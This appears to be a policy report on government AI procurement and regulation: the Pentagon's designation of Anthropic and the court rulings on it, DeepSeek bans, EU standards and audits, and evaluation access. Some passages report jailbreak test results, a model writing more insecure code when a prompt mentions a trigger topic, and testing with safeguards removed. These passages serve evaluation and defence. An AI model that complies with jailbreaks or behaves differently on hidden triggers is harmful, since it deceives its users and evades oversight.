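A government can exclude an AI supplier, even a domestic one, without using export controls, and it can make its contractors exclude that supplier too. In March 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, an American company, after they disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models.

### Designations, product bans and domestic supply

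A supply-chain risk designation is an official finding that a company's products could endanger government systems. The official who makes it usually has to give reasons, and the company can challenge them.

A legislature or ministry can ban a product by name without such a finding, as the US Congress did in 2017 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

A domestic-supply or "sovereign" requirement specifies which companies may sell to the government, for example those with European owners. It can exclude suppliers that nobody has accused of anything.

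| Measure | Date | Scope | Evidence of risk required | How a supplier can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US designation of Anthropic, section 3252 | 3 March 2026; a court set it aside on 27 August | The Pentagon's national security systems | A risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Federal district court |
| US designation of Anthropic, section 4713 | 3 March 2026; a court upheld it on 25 September | Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Reconsideration by the Pentagon, then a federal appeals court |
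| US defense law on DeepSeek | December 2025 | Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | None, because Congress named the developer | A constitutional challenge |
| Australian direction on DeepSeek | 4 February 2025 | Federal government systems and devices | An official's risk assessment | No special route for suppliers |
| Chinese guidance on foreign AI chips | Reported in November 2025 | Data centers with state funding | None published | None known |
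| Proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act | 20 January 2026 | Critical sectors such as energy and telecoms | Risks linked to the supplier's home country | EU courts |
| EU cloud sovereignty framework | October 2025 | Cloud services the European Commission buys | None, because bidders earn points for sovereignty | EU courts, after losing a tender |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

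The Pentagon began using a government version of Claude in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

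The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

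Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon's formal letters, dated 3 March, covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the US government had never before labelled an American company a supply chain risk.

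### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of the US military code covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Before using it, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, covers manipulation by "any person". Suppliers normally get notice and a chance to respond under this section, but Hegseth cited an urgent national security interest and acted immediately.

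In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it backed away from that claim in court. It did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, change or shut down a model on Pentagon systems. Lin held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that he had punished the company for its public criticism. She pointed out that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

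The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude, as that law uses the term, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, reasoning that the Pentagon had done business with the company throughout Anthropic's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

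According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This argument is stronger for the next version of Claude than for the one already installed. Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which reduces the risk, but a test can miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

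Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like sabotage, which is mentioned beside it, and warned that officials could now designate any contractor that enforces contract limits they dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, which could count as a supply-chain risk because it could deny the government access.

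Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

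The section 4713 designation applies in the meantime. Contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

### How a designation reaches subcontractors

Hegseth's announcement went much further than either law. Read literally, it would have stopped an aircraft maker with one Pentagon contract from using Claude in its work for airlines. Lin called this a "secondary boycott" and found no authority for it in section 3252.

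The lawful ban applies to suppliers through their contracts. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to put the prohibition into current and future contracts. A standard federal clause, FAR 52.204-30, forbids a contractor to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The contractor must include the same clause in its subcontracts, check a government database for new exclusions at least every three months, and report any excluded product within three business days of finding it.

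Suppose a shipbuilder with a Navy contract hires a software company to build a maintenance database. The software company pays a smaller firm to translate the ship's manuals, and that firm uses Claude. The translators have no contract with the Navy, but the ban still applies to them through the chain of contracts. They must stop using Claude for the manuals, but can still use it to translate menus for a hotel chain.

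The boundary is much less clear for shared systems. National Law Review asks whether the clause covers an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a federal contract. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question.

Customers appear to have reacted this broadly. Before Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case on 26 March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic, which was seeking a court order, forecast that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense-related customers. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion, though that figure doesn't measure what the change cost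 contractors.

### Government bans on Chinese models

Australia, Taiwan and several US states barred DeepSeek from government devices or systems within weeks of its R1 model's release in January 2025. Their main concern was DeepSeek's hosted app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, where the authorities can demand them.

A government can avoid that danger by running DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers, but it still has to trust how the model behaves. In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of its baseline tests, but in about 27% when a prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and didn't claim that DeepSeek had planned it. The flaws would be a problem for a buyer either way,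 and tests that never mention Tibet would miss the increase.

The US defense law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, wherever it is hosted. DeepSeek had no hearing and would probably struggle to challenge the ban in court. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit rejected Kaspersky's argument that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it without a trial. A supplier that Congress bans by name has fewer grounds for a challenge than one that an official designates after an investigation.

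### Domestic supply in China, Europe and the United States

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that China had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on the others. The reported rule goes further than Beijing's guidance to private companies on buying Nvidia chips, because a state-funded project has no obvious way to justify an exception.

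European proposals focus more on who controls a service. The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the European Commission identify high-risk suppliers from countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict their use in critical sectors. Mobile network operators would have 36 months to replace certain equipment. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on the proposal before it becomes binding.

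The Commission already applies a softer test to its own cloud purchases. Its October 2025 framework scores bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, and control over data and AI. Supply chain counts for the most, at 20% of the score. Bidders must also reach a minimum level in each area, whatever their total score. The Commission first used the framework in a tender worth up to €180 million.

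A broader measure, the Cloud and AI Development Act, could affect far more buyers. The Commission announced it in April 2025, saying it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years and have secure EU-based cloud services for the most critical uses. Foreign suppliers will care most about whether "EU-based" refers to where the data center is or who owns the provider, because they can build data centers in the EU but mostly can't change their ownership.

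The US General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, proposed a contract clause in March 2026 that would limit contractors to "American AI systems". The clause would also give the government the right to use the AI for any lawful purpose, the term Anthropic had just refused.

### What a supplier should do

A company that sells to governments can prepare for these rules in advance:

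1. List every model in its products and in the tools its staff use, with the developer, the host and the ultimate owner of each.
2. Sort its contracts by the restrictions they contain, including the ones it has to pass to subcontractors. A small supplier may have to ask its customer whether a government contract lies behind the order.
3. Record each model's origin. For open weights, this means the source of the download, a digital fingerprint of the file, the base model and any later training.
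4. Answer certification requests exactly as written. A company that stopped using Claude only in Pentagon work shouldn't certify that it doesn't use Claude at all, because a false statement to the government can lead to heavy penalties.
5. Choose a replacement from a different developer and test it on real work.
6. Repeat the checks when a supplier changes its model or its owner.

The third step can be hard. In March 2026, the American company Cursor acknowledged that its new coding model was built on Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot AI, after a user noticed the Kimi name in the software's traffic. A contractor that had relied on Cursor's American address would have recorded the wrong origin.

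### A US contractor with a Chinese model

A hypothetical company in Ohio sells software that summarizes repair reports. It downloaded a DeepSeek model, trained it further on 20,000 old reports, and runs it in Virginia. No prompts go to China, and DeepSeek can't change the company's copy.

The company can keep selling to a car-parts maker unless their contract forbids Chinese models. A civilian federal agency may have its own restriction, so the company has to check the contract and ask the agency. But the company can't use the model for a subcontractor on a Navy project, because the defense law depends on who developed the AI, and renaming the model or training it further doesn't change that.

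If the company had used Alibaba's Qwen instead, the answer would be less certain. The defense law names DeepSeek but not Qwen, though it addresses AI from China more generally, and the Pentagon can add restrictions. The company would need to read the definition in its contract, check whether Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and get a written answer from its customer.

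The obvious replacement is an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The company can reuse its 20,000 reports, but if DeepSeek wrote the example summaries, a strict customer might object to training the new model on them. The company should have people write or check new examples and then compare both models on reports that neither was trained on.

It also has to decide whether to keep two versions. If the Navy work brings in $400,000 a year and a second version costs $150,000 to maintain, the second version is worth having. Moving every customer to the new model would save the $150,000, but the car-parts maker would get worse summaries if the new model is weaker.

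### Security, punishment and protectionism

The Pentagon has a serious security argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If he is right, a commander might have had to wait for a company's approval during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions, and noted that the company had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

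This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model. Lin agreed that it could, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. It is a weaker reason to stop a distant subcontractor from translating manuals with Claude, since neither disputed limit affects that work. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's reply that reviewing Claude's uses system by system would be slow, expensive and uncertain. Even so, suppliers now know that if they insist on a usage limit, they can lose both the Pentagon and its contractors as customers. Some will probably stop asking for limits, including ones that would have prevented accidents.

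The charge of protectionism is strongest when a foreign supplier can do nothing to address the stated risk. China's chip guidance is an example, because Nvidia can't change the fact that its chips are foreign, and Huawei gains the orders. But China also has reason to fear depending on chips that the US government has cut off before.

Europe's position is similar. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to a 2025 estimate by Synergy Research Group, so European competitors would gain from ownership rules. But a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from US companies wherever they store it, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that the US government can also interrupt a service.

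France tries to address the ownership problem without giving up American technology. Its security certificate for sensitive cloud services, SecNumCloud, limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. S3NS, which the French defense company Thales controls, sells Google's cloud technology under these limits. This protects French agencies better against American demands for data than against an American export order, because S3NS still needs software updates from Google.

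## Meeting technical standards and choosing an accepted auditor

A company with every export license it needs can still be unable to sell an AI system in the European Union if it can't show that the system meets EU safety law. The easiest way to show this is usually to follow a European technical standard that the law recognizes. The EU recognized its first AI standard in October 2026, more than three years after asking for a set of them.

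### How a European standard gets legal force

The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. The duties are general. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but developers have to look elsewhere for a way to measure accuracy. Standards supply these details, and they gain legal force in five steps:

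1. The European Commission asks for the standards. It did this for the AI Act in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations that publish European standards.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote.
4. The Commission reviews the published standard to see whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
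5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

A system that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company may use another method, but must then prove that the method satisfies the law.

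EN 18286, which covers quality management, is the first AI standard to complete all five steps. It tells a company how to assign responsibilities, keep records and control changes to its AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it a harmonized standard in July, but a company that followed it in August could not yet rely on a presumption of conformity.

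Lawyers could still argue about whether the presumption covers quality management, which is in Article 17 of the Act. In its request, the European Commission describes a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system itself. The July 2026 amendments support a wider reading because they refer to standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations".

Standards also affect whether a company needs an outside assessor. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. But a company that sells software for identifying people in a crowd may assess its own product only if it follows harmonized standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an assessor that an EU government has approved for this work. If a standard is late, the company may therefore have to use a notified body.

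### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an exceptional measure under which a draft could skip the final vote if national bodies supported it in the earlier vote, called the enquiry. The committee would address their comments in the next version. This saves time, but a national body that finds a mistake may have to wait for a revision while companies use the faulty text.

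The table shows the first standard and three important drafts. The entries for the drafts come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, and describe the drafts as they stood in May and June 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Stage | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 | July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from May 2026 | No date found |
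| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, or automatic record-keeping | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | Planned for 30 May 2027 |

The logging draft reached the enquiry stage more than 15 months after the due date. Delays like this are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

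The Commission had proposed that the rules start only once standards and other support were available. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* reports that the legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took 94 days from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027 and takes as long, companies will have about three months to use it before the December deadline.

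Many existing systems will be exempt from these duties for a while. A hiring tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A competitor that launches a similar tool a week after the December 2027 deadline has to meet every requirement immediately.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

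The delay doesn't postpone a frontier developer's duties for the model itself, which began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

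These duties have no harmonized standard yet, and no notified body approves the model. Developers mostly rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, and it came out in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

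Signing a code of practice gives a developer less protection than following a harmonized standard. According to the July 2026 amendments, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although developers may rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code can still sell its model in the EU, but it has to show the Commission that its own methods meet the same legal duties. The sensible approach is to compare those methods with the Code measure by measure and provide evidence that each alternative works. The Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to be the benchmark even for developers that haven't signed it, such as Meta.

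### What a certificate shows about a model

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is the best-known standard that an AI company can be certified against. It covers the company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews the company uses to control its AI work. An auditor interviews staff and samples records, and might, for example, check that five recent projects each had the required risk assessment. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

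The auditor doesn't have to test whether the model can help someone build a weapon or whether users can get around its safeguards. Each developer also sets many of its own risk criteria, so two developers can hold the same certificate even if one releases a much more dangerous model. A certificate may cover only one product or department, and the developer may replace the model a month after the audit.

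Anthropic received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but the certificate covers management practices, so it couldn't settle the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5's safeguards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that organizations can use to assign responsibility for risks and to identify, measure and respond to them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also drafted guidance on running benchmark tests and reporting the results. Neither document has a pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify companies. But state laws can give such guidance some legal weight. Texas, for instance, offers some companies a defense if they find a violation themselves and substantially follow the NIST framework or a similar one.

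China's rules are more specific. Before a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must file the service with the internet regulator. The national standard GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, sets out the tests. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer.

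| Measure | What it examines | Who judges the result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The developer's quality management | The developer, or a notified body if the law requires one | Whether a particular system is accurate or fair |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organization's management of AI | A certification body | Whether a particular model is dangerous |
| NIST and CAISI guidance | How the developer handles risks and runs tests | Usually the developer | Whether the results are good enough |
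| Chinese standard and filing | Training data and answers to test questions | The developer, then the regulator | Whether the model has dangerous abilities that the questions don't cover |

Much of the Chinese test concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. A successful filing is therefore good evidence that a provider controls its service's output, but weak evidence that the model couldn't help with a serious cyberattack. To judge the cyberattack risk, a buyer needs test results for the exact model version, with details of which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to bypass them.

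### Who votes on standards

The national standards bodies that make up CEN vote on European AI standards, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. Companies can't vote directly. Once the members approve a standard, they all have to adopt it nationally without changes, including members outside the EU such as Britain and Norway.

Companies take part through national committees, and an American company can do so through a European subsidiary. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a JTC 21 member says they also lead the group that collects Norwegian views on risk management, quality management and bias. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies.

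Companies can afford to send experts to meetings for years. These experts know which requirements engineers can meet, but they also have a reason to prefer requirements that cost little. The Commission told a complainant that only participants receive the committee's minutes and membership list, so outsiders can't easily check how much influence these experts have. The European Ombudsman took up the complaint, and its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November.

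Each participating country has one vote on an ISO/IEC draft. The draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Neither China nor the United States can therefore block a standard alone.

### What world trade rules require

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how governments can use standards to keep out foreign goods. Governments must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones and avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. They must also base mandatory technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and let other countries comment on important drafts.

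It is reasonable for the EU to want EN 18286 even though ISO/IEC 42001 already exists, because ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organization manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. But an American developer that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 still has to pay for a second round of work, even if much of the paperwork is the same.

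The agreement does little to help a company challenge an AI rule. Only governments can bring cases, and the agreement covers goods, while a hosted model looks more like a service. Governments may also restrict trade for national security reasons. A government that loses a case can usually prevent a final ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

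### Who may audit

Certification bodies separate from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A customer should check that an accreditation body has approved the certifier for this standard. The ANSI National Accreditation Board gives this approval in the United States, and UKAS gives it in Britain. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI.

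Accreditation bodies check one another's work under an international arrangement, so a German customer can usually trust a certificate from an American certifier. But the certificate doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. As the Digi.no article points out, the Act doesn't require certification to an ISO standard.

EU notified bodies need separate approval, and must be based in an EU country and independent of the companies they assess. Under the July 2026 amendments, governments approve them for listed types of AI, with separate codes for generative systems and for emerging ones such as AI agents. An assessor approved only for AI that processes images couldn't assess a chatbot.

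Assessors that already approve medical devices or other products can assess the AI in those products under certain conditions, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a company builds a stand-alone high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body at the developer's expense.

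An auditor based only in the United States can't become an EU notified body unless a US-EU agreement covers AI. The 1998 US-EU mutual recognition agreement deals with products such as telecoms equipment. The auditor could instead set up a company in Ireland and apply there.

Independence is harder to secure than formal approval. An accredited certifier is not allowed to help a company design the management system that it later certifies. But the company chooses and pays the certifier, so the certifier has a reason to keep it as a customer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models should generally use independent outside evaluators. They don't have to if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

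### Audit rules in the United States

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an audit every year.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site without copying them.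 The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from asking developers to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work. This is an improvement, but the auditor largely checks the developer against a safety framework that the developer wrote. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lists subjects the framework must cover, including the protection of unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use. A developer could cover each subject but choose a weak safety threshold, and an auditor could still truthfully report that the developer had complied.

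The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. Large developers may care more about the published report than about the penalty, because customers and other regulators can read it.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had a defense in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, without requiring developers to hire an auditor. Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, before passing it.

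The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a broader reach but less legal force. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Measure | Is an audit required? | Who chooses or approves the auditor? | What can follow a breach? |
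|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer chooses one that meets the law's tests | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813, as first proposed | No | The state would approve private certifiers | The developer could lose its certification and legal defense |
| California AB 1405, as proposed | No | Auditors would join a state register | People could report the auditor to the state |
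| White House accord | The companies promise one | No public approval procedure found | No legal penalty |

DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the US government would license the organizations that audit large frontier developers. Licensing would address a practical weakness of the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. With licensing, someone other than the developer would at least have checked the auditor. But licensing could create a bottleneck if the government approved only two or three organizations.

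### A US developer enters the EU

Suppose a developer in Chicago has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By June 2028, the developer has an Illinois audit report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. It wants to offer the model in the EU for the first time, together with a tool that ranks job applicants.

The model is far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the company has to meet the duties for general-purpose models. The hiring tool is a separate high-risk system. The company can carry out the required assessment itself, but must finish it before selling the tool.

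| What the company has | What it can reuse | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, job descriptions, internal audits and training records | Compare them with Article 17, preferably using EN 18286, and fill the gaps |
| Illinois safety framework | Risk thresholds, safeguards and security measures | Adapt them to EU law or the Code, which also covers harmful manipulation |
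| Illinois audit report | Evidence that internal controls work | Arrange outside model evaluations if the Code calls for them |
| Model test results | Results for the same model version, with a record of the methods | Repeat tests after important changes, and test any EU risks that the earlier tests missed |
| Incident reporting system | The staff, logs and procedures | Add EU recipients, definitions and deadlines |
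| Hiring tool's engineering records | Design documents and accuracy tests | Complete the EU assessment, including risks of discrimination and human oversight |

The company must also appoint a representative in the EU, notify the Commission about the model, and publish the training-data summary. For the hiring tool, it has to sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE mark that shows compliance with EU law, and register the tool in an EU database.

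No EU authority has to accept the Illinois audit as a substitute for any of this. The company should still submit it, because it shows the AI Office how an outsider judged the company's controls. The contract with the auditor should permit this, since confidentiality terms written for Illinois might prevent the company from sharing the full report with the AI Office.

Recognition in the other direction is also limited. Latham & Watkins note that Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but mention no such option for EU rules. A separate Illinois bill would have treated a developer's safety plan as sufficient if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Such a clause would let a developer prepare one safety plan for both Illinois and the EU, but Illinois would have to accept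 changes to the requirements without having a vote on them.

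## Testing another country's models

A government can download and test a foreign model if the developer publishes the weights. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of several DeepSeek models, which it could run without permission from DeepSeek or Beijing. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American models, but anyone with enough chips can check its results.

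Closed models are much harder to test from abroad. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can study an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees, and the US government can stop the developer from agreeing.

### What a foreign evaluator needs

A foreign evaluator may need all of the following:

1. **Access.** The developer has to consent, unless a law lets the evaluator demand access.
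2. **An export license.** The developer needs one if the test would release controlled technology, or if BIS has restricted the model by letter.
3. **Clearance for each tester.** When a foreign institute shares controlled US technology with its own staff, US rules look at each person's citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian scientist in London may therefore need permission that her British colleagues don't. Her own government may also require security vetting.
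4. **A secure place to work.** The developer may insist on temporary accounts, a record of everything the testers do, or a supervised room.
5. **An agreement on publication.** The two sides have to settle what the evaluator may publish and whether the developer can remove details that would help an attacker.

Licenses are currently the smallest obstacle in most cases. The US control on model weights is gone, so a developer could probably send most unpublished weights to a British institute without a license. But BIS could suddenly impose a license requirement by sending another letter like the one in June.

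### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access shows them some of its internal workings, and white-box access shows them all of them. The table splits black-box access into two rows because testing a model without its safeguards raises different questions from testing it with them.

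| Level | What the tester can do | What this can reveal | What it adds to the permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries (black-box) | Ask questions and read the answers | Obvious dangers and weak safeguards | The developer's consent, if the model is unreleased |
| No safeguards (black-box) | Query a version without refusal training or filters | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Secure handling of answers, and a license if an answer contains controlled technology |
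| Fine-tuning (mostly grey-box) | Train the model further on the tester's own examples | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | Protection for the examples and results, and a possible license if the tester takes the new weights away |
| Inspection (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal calculations | Hidden behavior, including some that a developer or attacker planted | The strictest security, and a possible license for the model itself |

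If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an ordinary user can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testers can find out by using a version without safeguards. But that version's answers are more likely to contain controlled technical information, so a test can require a license even if normal use would not.

Rare behavior is hard to find by asking questions. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance that a tester sees it at least once in n attempts is:

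Chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a particular answer about once in 1,000 attempts, a tester has a 39% chance of seeing it in 500 attempts and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A tester with grey-box access can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and can often estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. Charnock and colleagues point out a drawback for the developer, which is that testers can also use these probabilities to infer the model's size and parts of its design.

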